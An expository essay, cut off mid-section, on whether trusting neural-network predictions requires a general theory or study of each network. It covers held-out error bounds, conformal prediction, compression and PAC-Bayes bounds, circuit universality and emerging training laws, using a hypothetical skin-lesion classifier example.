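# Whether trusting neural networks' predictions needs a universal theory or a separate understanding of each network

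## The argument, and what trust in a prediction can mean

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Engineers choose the layout, but the rules by which the network reaches its answers come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a collection of examples. People therefore use many networks whose accuracy they have measured but whose workings they do not understand. One response is to look for a general theory of deep networks (those with many layers) that would let people judge how far to trust any of them. Another is to hold that no such theory exists and that people must study each network separately.

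### Two classifiers with the same score

In a hypothetical case, a hospital tests two image classifiers, A and B, that label photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. A has many narrow layers and B has a few wide ones. On 10,000 photographs that were not used to train either one, each gets 200 wrong. Do they deserve the same trust?

A network's architecture is its design before training, including its depth, its width and which units connect to which. According to Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* (2019), engineers choose an architecture by broad rules of thumb, and for images they usually pick "convolutional" networks, which repeat one pattern of connections from layer to layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that amplifies or dampens the signal passing along it. Training changes the weights step by step to shrink the gap between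 the network's outputs and the right answers. People set that goal, but how the network meets it is "a product of the training" (*Deep Learning and Model Independence*, 2025). Each training run begins from a random starting point, its seed. If the hospital retrains A from another seed, it gets a different network with the same architecture.

The 10,000 photographs are held-out cases, which are examples kept out of training and used to measure error. If the hospital later buys a new camera or starts to see patients from another region, its new photographs will differ in character from the earlier ones, a change called a distribution shift.

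A network's representation of a photograph is the pattern of activity that the photograph produces in a layer's units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a particular weighted combination of units, called a direction in its activity. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image network InceptionV1, describes units that respond to curves at a given angle and a car detector that combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that together carry out one computation, such as the car detector and the features feeding it. The mechanism is the computation by which the network gets from input to answer, described in terms of its features and circuits.

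Now suppose that A labels a lesion by its colour and outline, while B relies largely on the ink that surgeons draw around lesions they already suspect. Ink is an excellent clue in photographs from the same clinics, and both networks score 98% on them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts a 2019 report of a real skin-lesion network that relied strongly on such markings.

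### Four claims about a prediction

To call a network's predictions trustworthy may be to make any of four claims, and the hospital's test supports them very unevenly.

The test evidence bears most directly on the average error for cases like those tested. D'Amour and colleagues describe a held-out test as a contract about a predictor's aggregate performance on future data from the same source. For both A and B, the evidence points to an error rate near 2%, and generalization bounds (proved upper limits on error for new cases from that source) can make such statements exact without anyone examining how the networks work inside. A and B therefore deserve equal trust on average error, regardless of the ink.

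A patient instead wants one particular answer to be correct. *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (2020) separates trust in an individual answer from trust in a network as a whole, and the case of A and B shows why the two differ. With only two labels, A and B disagree on a photograph exactly when only one of them is wrong. Without any change in their scores, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 photographs, if they make the same 200 mistakes, to 400, if they share none.

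Most classifiers also output a confidence, but even a well-calibrated confidence describes an average over a smaller group of cases, not the single case. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the photographs to which it gives a 90% chance of malignancy are malignant. Confident errors are the most likely to go unnoticed, because systems in use often accept confident answers automatically. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) attributes part of this problem to the usual confidence score, which is the highest probability the network assigns to any label. Internal activity can vary in directions that barely change this score, so a very unusual photograph can still get a confident label.

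Error after a distribution shift is another separate question. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in their random seed. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the original photographs was no use for predicting which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

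On ObjectNet, a set of images of familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies' average accuracy was 25.9%, and their accuracies differed by only 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images, against about 25% on ImageNet photographs of the same classes of object. Some of that rise is unsurprising, since networks that are usually wrong have more ways to disagree. Even so, the choice among the 50 networks matters to someone who must act on a single answer, though not to someone who cares only about average error on ObjectNet.

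Ideally, a network's confidence would drop when inputs differ from its training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods of estimating uncertainty on three artificial datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test cases, but none of the neural-network methods gave estimates that consistently reflected the lack of evidence for inputs far from the training data. They acknowledge that three artificial datasets are a narrow base, but the results are enough to show that good calibration on familiar cases does not guarantee appropriate uncertainty on unfamiliar ones.

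Finally, there is the chance of a rare, severe failure. Suppose some odd combination of lighting and skin tone makes B label an obvious melanoma benign, and this combination turns up once in 100,000 photographs. A test on 10,000 photographs would have about a 90% chance of missing it, but a service that handles a million would encounter it about ten times. B could have an average error of 2% with or without this defect.

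### The argument in four steps

The case for studying every network separately runs as follows.

1. Trust beyond the tested cases requires knowing the network's mechanism.
2. Without a general theory of deep networks, nothing ensures that two networks share a mechanism.
3. So somebody must examine each network separately.
4. So nobody can give trust uniformly to all networks.

Strad, a newcomer to the field, gives a popular version of the middle steps on the Effective Altruism Forum. Strad argues that if networks do not converge on the same processes, each new network needs its own theory, as if biologists had to start again with every species.

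*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) gives a philosophical defence of step 1. It divides a model's uncertainty into a statistical part, whose distribution is known, and a systematic part, which covers everything else, including the possibility that the model is the wrong one. Data alone cannot settle the systematic part, because however many photographs the hospital collects, infinitely many models fit them all and still give different predictions for the next one. An error estimate therefore always rests on assumptions, and Scorzato concludes that assessing a model's reliability requires being able to interpret it.

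The need for assumptions is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that they must be about the inside of the network. The held-out test rests on the assumption that future photographs come from the same source, which is enough for a claim about average error. Step 1 is therefore weakest for that claim and much more plausible for the other three. Scorzato also exempts uses in which something else checks the answer. For example, if a laboratory tests the candidate drugs a network proposes, we can rely on those tests instead of the network. A safety-critical system that must act in real time has no such check.

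A method that predicted failures under shift without any account of mechanism would be evidence against step 1. Shin and Kim built one partial example, a detector that checks how typical a network's internal activity is for the label the network gives, including variation that the usual score misses. Across five image networks, it matched or beat that score in 382 of 385 comparisons under shift, although they had tuned it on ordinary data alone. The detector gives better warnings about doubtful answers without explaining the network's computation, but it doesn't give the error rate on the new camera's photographs. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reviews related work in which compact representations are associated with good test accuracy, and reports that the relationship is more complicated under shift.

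Step 2 is easy to accept as worded, because it concerns only the lack of a guarantee. Whether networks do share mechanisms has to be tested by experiment, and observing behaviour alone may not be enough. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical laws at a fixed delay after the input. Tests that set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the systems apart, however many are run. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

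The same group examined ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differ only in random seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". All ten networks were 91% to 99% accurate. In two of them, a single attention head (a component that carries information between positions in a text) was enough to carry the answer. Four needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest sufficient set found in the last had five. So networks with the same architecture and training data can still use different circuits for the same task.

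Other signs that networks differ are weaker evidence than they seem. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks in pools of 100 and measured separately three things that are easily confused: how many networks come close to the best accuracy, how often those networks disagree about an input, and how often they agree while relying on different parts of it. These measures did not rise and fall together. Varying the starting weights, for example, often left fewer near-best networks but more disagreement among them. The researchers compared what the networks relied on using maps that score each part of an input for its relevance to the answer, and they warn that different maps do not prove different mechanisms.

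Shared training data can also give us reason to apply findings about one network to another, even without a general theory. If A and B trained on the same photographs, and ink predicts the label in those photographs, then finding that B relies on ink is a good reason to check whether A does too. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish defects that help a network fit its training data, which should recur in networks trained the same way, from defects that depend on the random seed, which need not recur.

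Direct comparison of networks can also weaken the move from step 2 to step 3. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks implement the same algorithm without specifying the algorithm. On the John-and-Mary task, Pythia models of very different sizes were equivalent to one another by this test and mostly unlike the GPT-2 family. If that holds, a researcher could study the small Pythia model and apply the explanation to the large one. But the test relied on earlier work that had located the relevant circuits, so it did not remove the need to examine each network. The result can be reconciled with the ten Pythia runs because an algorithm and the number of heads carrying it out are different levels of description. Anyone who says that two networks share a mechanism therefore has to specify the level.

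Step 4 follows less directly than it seems to. Trust in a prediction concerns the network's output. If A and B gave the same label to every possible photograph, their inner differences would not matter to a patient who wants a correct diagnosis. Mechanism matters to this kind of trust as evidence about untested inputs, and different mechanisms may support the same verdict. "Uniformly" is also ambiguous. The hospital might trust A and B to different degrees and still hold both to the same standard, as it did when it gave them the same 10,000 photographs. The relevant question for step 4 is whether such a common standard can cover the other three claims as well as the one about average error.

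### Three things called a universal theory

The "general theory" in step 2 could be any of three different things. It could be a guarantee that holds for any predictor, whatever is inside it, which is what generalization bounds aim to provide. It could be a law of how networks train. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory of this kind is emerging and calls it "learning mechanics". Or it could be a catalogue of mechanisms that networks have in common.

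These cannot substitute for one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, sorts existing theories by the quantity each one controls. Approximation theory, for example, concerns how close a class of networks can come to a target function, but it does not explain how training would find a network that comes that close. The field does not have a complete theory, which would have to explain how the separate answers interact.

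Only a catalogue, or a law of training detailed enough to produce one, would supply what is missing according to step 2. A guarantee that holds for any predictor would not refute step 2, but would make it irrelevant to average error. A law of training might predict how error falls as the data grow without predicting whether B uses the ink.

In *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023) propose that each filter (a small pattern detector in an image network) picks out a few clusters of possible labels, with less noise in later layers. They tested this in two architectures, VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, on standard image collections. Two architectures are little evidence for a universal mechanism. The description is also so coarse that A and B might both fit it, even though one relies on the lesion and the other on the ink.

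The idea of a catalogue depends on the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues stated as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They offered it as speculation and called their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly low-level features, such as curve detectors, found in several image architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also noted that correlation could mislead earlier comparisons, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies can be highly correlated and still be different features.

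Olah and colleagues thought much depends on whether the hypothesis is true. If it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in one model after another. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others from scratch. The hospital might then apply to B what it learned from A about how edges and curves combine into the outline of a lesion, but it would still have to check B for the ink.

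## Certifying error rates without knowing how the network works

The hospital can put a limit on how often network B errs without knowing about the ink. Three procedures can do this for a network of any architecture, without anyone having to find a feature or a circuit. One uses a held-out test, one replaces single answers with calibrated sets of answers, and one uses how small a file engineers can compress the network into. Their guarantees depend on where the cases come from and on what the engineers had already seen when they chose the network.

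### A limit from a held-out test

B got 200 of 10,000 held-out photographs wrong. Its true error rate is the share it would get wrong over an unlimited supply of photographs from the same source. This could be above 2%, because the hospital may by luck have drawn an easy 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far above. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, state it in this form:

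true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/β) / 2n)

Here n is the number of test cases and β is the chance that the limit fails. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122, so B's true error is at most about 3.2% at 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated samples. If many hospitals each drew their own 10,000 photographs, at most about one in twenty would compute a limit below the true error.

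Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even in the most variable case, an error rate near 50%, but errors at a rate of 2% vary much less. An exact binomial calculation, which gives the probability of 200 or fewer errors for each possible true rate, lowers the limit to about 2.25%.

Neither calculation depends on how the network works. A and B get the same limit, as would a panel of dermatologists who made 200 mistakes. But the hospital does need to finalize the network before looking at the test cases, and to draw those cases independently from the same source as the future ones.

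Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 networks and keeps the best. If each limit has a 5% chance of failing, up to 50 of them may fail, and choosing the network with the lowest test error favours those whose error was low by chance. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% among all the networks, so that each limit has a 0.005% chance of failing. For a network with 2% test error, the Hoeffding limit then rises from 3.2% to about 4.2%. With a million networks, it would be about 4.9%. The limit rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of networks.

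The hospital gets a limit this low only if all 1,000 networks exist before the test. But engineers often look at a score, change something, and test again on the same photographs. Each new network then depends on the test set, and a safe limit has to cover every network that the engineers might have built after every possible sequence of scores. A score on 10,000 photographs can take 10,001 values, so 99 earlier scores could lead to about 10,001⁹⁹ different versions of the hundredth network. For a test error of 2%, the Hoeffding limit is now about 23%. That is a worst case, and engineers who aren't trying to exploit the test will probably end up much closer to 2%, but they can no longer prove it. A network that does clearly worse on fresh photographs from the same source is a sign that the test set has been overused. Keeping a second test set and using it only once avoids the problem.

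Dependence between cases causes a similar problem. If the 10,000 photographs show 1,000 patients ten times each, and B tends to get all ten photographs of a patient right or all ten wrong, the hospital effectively has closer to 1,000 cases than 10,000. Treating each patient as one case raises the Hoeffding limit to 5.9%. The hospital can detect this dependence by checking whether the errors cluster by patient or clinic.

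Distribution shift is a worse problem, because photographs from the old camera, however many there are, can't establish a limit on the error for photographs from the new one. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that would have had almost the same limit on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more on pixelated ones. Measuring the change in error requires correctly labelled cases from the new source. Fairly few are needed, since 1,000 independent labelled photographs from the new camera would give a new Hoeffding limit 3.9 percentage points above the measured error.

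### Sets of answers that are right 95% of the time

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any model that can score possible answers.

Suppose a network assigns probabilities to 20 skin conditions, and a hospital wants sets that contain the correct condition 95% of the time. The hospital takes 999 labelled photographs that were not used in training. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct condition, so a high score means the network gave the correct condition a low probability. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the set for each new photograph contains every condition the network gives a probability of at least 10%. A photograph with 55% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis and less than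 10% for everything else gets the set "eczema or psoriasis".

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among them. In 950 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the correct condition. In general, for n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence.

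A poor network's prediction sets have the same 95% coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) as a good network's, but they are longer. A network that guessed at random would produce sets listing nearly all 20 conditions. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases, the coverage from any one calibration will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

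A more serious limitation is that the guarantee averages over patients. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, where the ranges are right 95% of the time. If patients under 25 made up 5% of cases, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still meet the guarantee, provided they were right for everyone else.

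In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a general limit on how far a group's coverage can fall below the target. The limit is α(1 − π)/π, where π is the group's share of the population. At α = 0.05, it is 95 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of patients and 20 points for one that makes up 20%.

Real shortfalls are smaller, but they tend to affect the patients for whom a forecast matters most. Zhong and colleagues used two neural forecasters to predict markers of Alzheimer's disease in two groups of volunteers. With a single threshold for everyone, overall coverage met the target, but coverage for patients at high genetic risk or with more severe disease averaged 6.1 points below it. Across groups defined by sex, age, education and race, coverage met the target on average but missed it for some groups, such as patients aged 80 or over.

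They also report that coverage fell short in 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, forecaster and target. That count seems to include failures of separate calibration for each group as well as failures of the single threshold. In one of the two cohorts, with one of the forecasters and a 95% target, only one of nine groups fell more than one percentage point short under the single threshold. That group had the most severe dementia ratings, and its coverage was 87.5%.

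Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, offer modest evidence that these failures don't depend on how a model works inside. They predicted whether molecules cross from the blood into the brain, using a random forest (a collection of decision trees), a network that reads the molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, and a classifier built on a chemical language model. All three reached the 90% coverage target overall but fell well short on the rarer class, where coverage was 64.8% for the random forest and 63.3% for the graph network. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the random forest's coverage of the rarer class to 90.3%, and its prediction sets grew from an average of 1.05 labels to 1.26. The hospital could find and fix this kind of fault without knowing how its model works inside.

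But separate thresholds need enough cases in every group. With nine calibration cases, even setting the threshold at the largest score gives only 90% coverage, and a 95% target requires at least 19 cases. When Zhong and colleagues calibrated separately for the patients with the most severe dementia, coverage fell from 87.5% to 72.5%. They raised it to 95% by pooling scores from several rounds of calibration and keeping every group's threshold at or above the general one. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) describes the same trade-off for 12 groups defined by race and education. A single threshold gave the groups 86.7% to 92.3% coverage against a target of 90%, and separate thresholds widened the spread.

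Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, for numerical predictions, no method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for every individual patient without assumptions about the data. Where inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 95% coverage at almost every input, whatever the source of the data, would have to give ranges of infinite average length. Exactly the same input almost never comes up twice, so the data cannot rule out a sudden jump in outcomes at any given input.

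They then weaken the demand to 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They prove that this is hardly easier to achieve, because no method can do substantially better than one that aims for 99.5% coverage overall, which usually means very wide ranges. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still counts such results among the fundamental limits of the field.

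A guarantee is still possible for a limited collection of groups that someone names in advance, but choosing those groups can require some idea of how the network works. The hospital would easily think of patients over 80, but it would think of melanomas that no surgeon has marked with ink only if someone had found out, or guessed, that B relies on the ink.

### What training data alone can guarantee

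A held-out test measures the accuracy of a network that already exists. Without assumptions about the world, no one can guarantee before testing that a training procedure will produce accurate networks. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996.

For example, suppose lesions differ only in three yes-or-no traits, so that there are eight kinds. A network learns whether each of five kinds is benign or malignant and has to predict the labels of the other three. There are eight ways to label those three. If all eight ways are equally likely, every learning procedure will get 1.5 of the three right on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

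The theorem doesn't undermine held-out tests, because the test cases themselves show how well the network does on the source that the hospital cares about. The assumption that the theorem makes necessary is about the world, so the theorem also doesn't show that trust requires knowing how the network works. For example, one might assume that short rules describe lesions better than long ones, and then prefer networks that implement short rules.

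Compression turns that preference into a limit on error that uses only training data. Training error is normally too optimistic, since training adjusted the weights to fit those very examples. But the hospital could correct for choosing among 1,000 networks, and the same correction works here if it counts every network that training might have produced. A file of a given number of bits can specify at most 2^bits different networks, and the logarithm of that number is bits · ln 2. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the resulting limit, which for an error rate is

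error ≤ training error + √((bits · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where bits is the length of the compressed network, n is the number of independent training examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails.

For a network that compresses to 8 million bits, or one megabyte, a million training examples give an upper limit on the true error of about 167 percentage points above the training error. Researchers call such a limit vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. With a billion examples, the same network's true error is at most about 5.3 points above its training error, because the limit tightens as the number of bits per example falls.

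Anyone using the formula must fix the decompression method before seeing the training data. Otherwise they could store the network in the decompression program and claim that the compressed file is one bit long. The limit applies to the decompressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this idea. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads a total weight of 1 over all possible networks, giving more to those that seem simpler or more likely. After training, the analyst can choose a distribution over networks instead of a single one. The penalty depends on how far this distribution differs from the initial one. If the analyst chooses a single network and gave more initial weight to networks with shorter files, the result is close to the compression formula.

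Older bounds did much worse. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted those labels perfectly. Many bounds of the time depended only on the range of functions an architecture could represent. Such a bound gives the same penalty whether the labels are real or random, so it cannot explain why networks trained on real labels do well on new photographs.

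The compression formula does distinguish the two cases. A network that has fitted a million random two-way labels must contain about a million bits, because one could read the labels back from it. The formula then adds 59 points to a training error of zero, giving an upper limit of 59%, which is above the true error of 50%. Real labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may compress to a much shorter file.

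Also in 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed PAC-Bayes error limits below 100% for small networks with many more weights than training examples. They did this by searching for a distribution of networks that fitted the data and stayed close to the initial one.

Wilson (2025) argues from this line of work in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that deep learning never required a new theory of generalization. Wilson shows that a polynomial of degree 150, like a neural network, can fit pure noise and still describe structured data sensibly if training penalises its higher powers more heavily. On this view, a very flexible model is safe if it mildly favours simple solutions, as large networks do. Computing a limit on the error rate can be almost mechanical. One trains the network, measures its training error and the size of its stored file, and puts both numbers into the formula.

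Wilson makes a good case that one kind of universal theory already exists and covers polynomials as well as networks. But we can't infer what rule a file contains from its short length. For example, "malignant if there is ink" is a very short rule, and it would give B an excellent limit on its error rate for photographs from the same clinics.

A valid bound on a network's error may not rise and fall with the real error. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proposed seven tests for theories that produce such bounds, including whether a bound captures differences between architectures and whether it falls as training data grow. They cite bounds, based on the size of a network's weights, that rise with more training data even as the measured error falls. Such a bound can still serve as a safe upper limit, but it is not suitable for choosing between A and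 B.

### Limits for large language models

Until recently, the main obstacle was that engineers could not compress large networks enough. They usually shrink a network by storing each weight less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 32. The compressed file still grows in proportion to the number of weights, regardless of how much the network has learned.

Qiu and colleagues compress the training process instead. A "student" model generates random pieces of text, and a "teacher" model, trained on real data, picks which ones the student learns from. Anyone who has the student's starting weights and random seed can regenerate all of these pieces, so the file only records the teacher's picks. Recording a pick takes very few bits when the two models largely agree.

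They applied this to language models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The files came to around one bit per weight. A model with a billion weights would need about 0.05 bits per training token, compared with 0.2 bits at 4 bits per weight. Their limits were better than those for a hypothetical 4-bit model that lost no accuracy, and the limits tightened as models grew.

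Successive tokens in a text are not independent, so Qiu and colleagues use a version of the bound that earlier researchers had adapted for dependent data. The bound limits the student's average error in predicting the next token. It does not cover the teacher or show whether the model's answers to questions are true.

Lamb and colleagues certified models that make something closer to a practical decision. These "judges" are language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They adjusted existing judges to new safety data using extremely small sets of numbers. In one configuration for a judge with 8 billion weights, the adjustment took 80 bits, the size of ten characters of text. The original model adds nothing to the file size, as long as its developers did not use the certificate's examples to build it. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap but did not rule it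 out.

On the largest of the four datasets, with about 300,000 examples, the five judges had test errors of 16.2% to 21.3% and certified limits of 16.9% to 22.6%. A standard, larger kind of adjustment gave test errors of about 14%, but it took at least 800,000 bits and its certified limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing. On the smallest dataset, with 792 examples, one small adjustment had a test error of 20.4% and a certified limit of 39.4%.

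On the two smallest datasets, a plain held-out test gave a tighter limit on the error rate than compression did once the researchers set aside around 10% of the labelled examples. On a larger dataset, 1% was enough. Compression is therefore most helpful when labelled examples are too scarce to set aside, since someone with 10,000 spare labelled photographs can test the network on them.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to models that learn by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the answer. They first trained a "teacher" with no restriction on its size, then trained a compact adjustment of the same 4-billion-weight model to imitate it, and certified only the compact version. To account for randomness in the model's answers as well as in the sample of questions, they treated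 the random numbers behind each answer as part of the input.

In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was 6–11% below the compact model's measured accuracy. It was also 9–51% above the model's accuracy before training, which proved that the improvement extended to new questions of the same kind. The compact models kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. It is unclear how well the method scales, because each domain had more than 400,000 training questions and leading models have far more than 4 billion weights.

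An error certificate that seems to have no drawbacks deserves suspicion. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report upper limits on the error of 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights, without compressing them. One network had a 20% error on validation images and a limit of 30%. They divide the space of possible inputs into regions, count the training examples in each, and add a penalty based on those counts to the training error.

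As stated, this theorem can guarantee a low error for a network that fails on new images, because the penalty does not depend on the network. A network that had memorised its training images and failed on all others would have a training error of zero and get the same modest penalty, but its true error would be close to 100%. The calculation would be sound for a network that its engineers had fixed without seeing the examples, but in that case Hoeffding's inequality is better. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 20.5% for a measured error of 20%, if nobody has used those images to choose the network.

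Compression bounds share the weaknesses of the held-out test. Engineers may choose among several versions of a network after seeing the data, but the bound must account for that choice. Lamb and colleagues add log₂ K bits for a choice among K configurations. If the original model had already trained on the examples used for the certificate, a fresh test might reveal an error rate above the certified limit.

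The certificate no longer holds under distribution shift. Lamb and colleagues point out that even changing the prompts or the model being judged requires a new calculation. The remedy for shift is another held-out test. Zhu and colleagues show that, with labelled examples from the new domain that were not used to choose the model, the compression penalty disappears and only a Hoeffding-type penalty remains.

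### Which kinds of trust need no theory of mechanism

Certifying a network's average error on cases like those tested does not require understanding how the network works. The hospital can certify A, B or any other network to the same standard, and the first step of the argument for studying each network separately does not hold for claims about average error.

The rate of rare, severe failures can also be certified in principle, but this takes a lot of data. To show at 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 photographs, the hospital would need about 300,000 independent, correctly labelled photographs without a single such failure. It may be able to collect that many for a common skin condition. Collecting enough is infeasible for failures that occur once in a billion cases. Knowing how the network computes its answer would be valuable if it allowed people to rule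 out such failures with less data.

We can't guarantee that one particular answer is correct. The best available substitute is a guarantee about a group to which the patient belongs. This substitute works well only if someone has named the right group, and the ink example shows how a relevant group can go unnoticed.

These methods help least with claims about error after a shift. Once the hospital has labelled photographs from the new camera, it can treat them as a new source and certify average error again. Until then, it needs some reason other than B's score on photographs from the old camera to expect B's rule to keep working.

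## What general theories of deep learning predict and what they leave out

A theory of how networks train might supply that reason. If researchers could calculate from the architecture and the training photographs which rule a network would learn, the hospital would know about the ink before B was used with the new camera. Nobody can do this yet, and the two general accounts considered here predict less. Learning mechanics is mainly about averages over a training run or a test set. The physicist Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University measures how single parts of an image network narrow down the possible labels, and proposes that the pattern is universal.

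### Five kinds of evidence for a mechanics of training

The lack of a theory is surprising in one way, because engineers know a network's architecture, training data, goal and update rule exactly and can record every weight at every step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* attributes the difficulty to complexity, since a huge number of weights affect one another as they change. The paper looks for laws about totals and averages instead of following individual weights, much as physicists do with the particles in a gas. It prefers accurate predictions of the average case to proved limits on the worst case. Many of the laws concern the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers.

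The paper offers five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging. One is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, so the network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, whose product u has to reach a target s, the strength of some clue in the data. If both weights start small and equal, and training takes tiny steps, u changes at the rate 2u(s − u). It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. If u starts at 0.001, the network half learns a clue of strength 4 after 1.0 units of time, and a clue of strength 1 after 3.5. In 2014 Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that larger linear networks with suitable starting weights also learn the components of a task one after another, strongest first.

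If ink is the strongest clue in the hospital's photographs, a linear network of this kind will learn it first. Practical networks aren't linear, but researchers often see them learn simpler functions first as well. The result is another reason to check A for ink too, though it doesn't show that A relies on ink.

Another kind of evidence comes from theoretical networks with infinitely many units in each layer, which are often easier to analyse than small ones. There are two such limits, which differ in how strongly engineers scale down the last layer before training. In the "lazy" limit, the network's internal representations barely change during training, while in the "rich" limit they change and the network learns features. In a 2019 experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 200 units to imitate one with only three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small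 number, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When they used a large number, the weights hardly moved, yet the loss still fell. One number chosen before training can therefore determine whether a network learns features, and researchers can't tell from a falling loss which kind of training took place.

Researchers have also found simple laws by measurement. One concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When every training step uses all the data, with a learning rate (step size) of η, sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01) and stays there. On a parabola with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, so if c is more than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it. Real networks stay near this threshold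 without diverging because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

The fourth kind of evidence concerns hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the width of each layer. Theorists have worked out how some of these settings should change when others do. The best-known example is the rule for learning rates discussed below.

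The last is that different networks sometimes behave alike. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Imbue, a company that supports the research, published an interview with Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin, who co-wrote the paper. Kunin says there that without some universality of this kind, "every different model would require its own theory". Strad argues something similar, but Kunin thinks the evidence favours universality. Networks' internal representations can also look alike, though how alike depends on the measure.

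The image generators produce similar outputs, but they may do so through different mechanisms. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, adds in the interview that they agree only if their training data come from roughly the same source. Networks that agree on familiar data can also disagree on other data, as the copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained did.

### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

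A scaling law relates a network's final loss to its number of weights, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Within a family of architectures, the loss follows a power law, so multiplying the number of weights by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor.

Suppose a company trains language models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights, and they reach losses of 4.00, 3.40 and 2.89. (These numbers are invented.) Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.85, which gives the formula

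loss = 2.89 × (weights / 1 billion)^−0.0706

because 10^−0.0706 is 0.85. For a model with 10 billion weights and enough data, the forecast is 2.46. The company can calculate this before it pays for the large training run.

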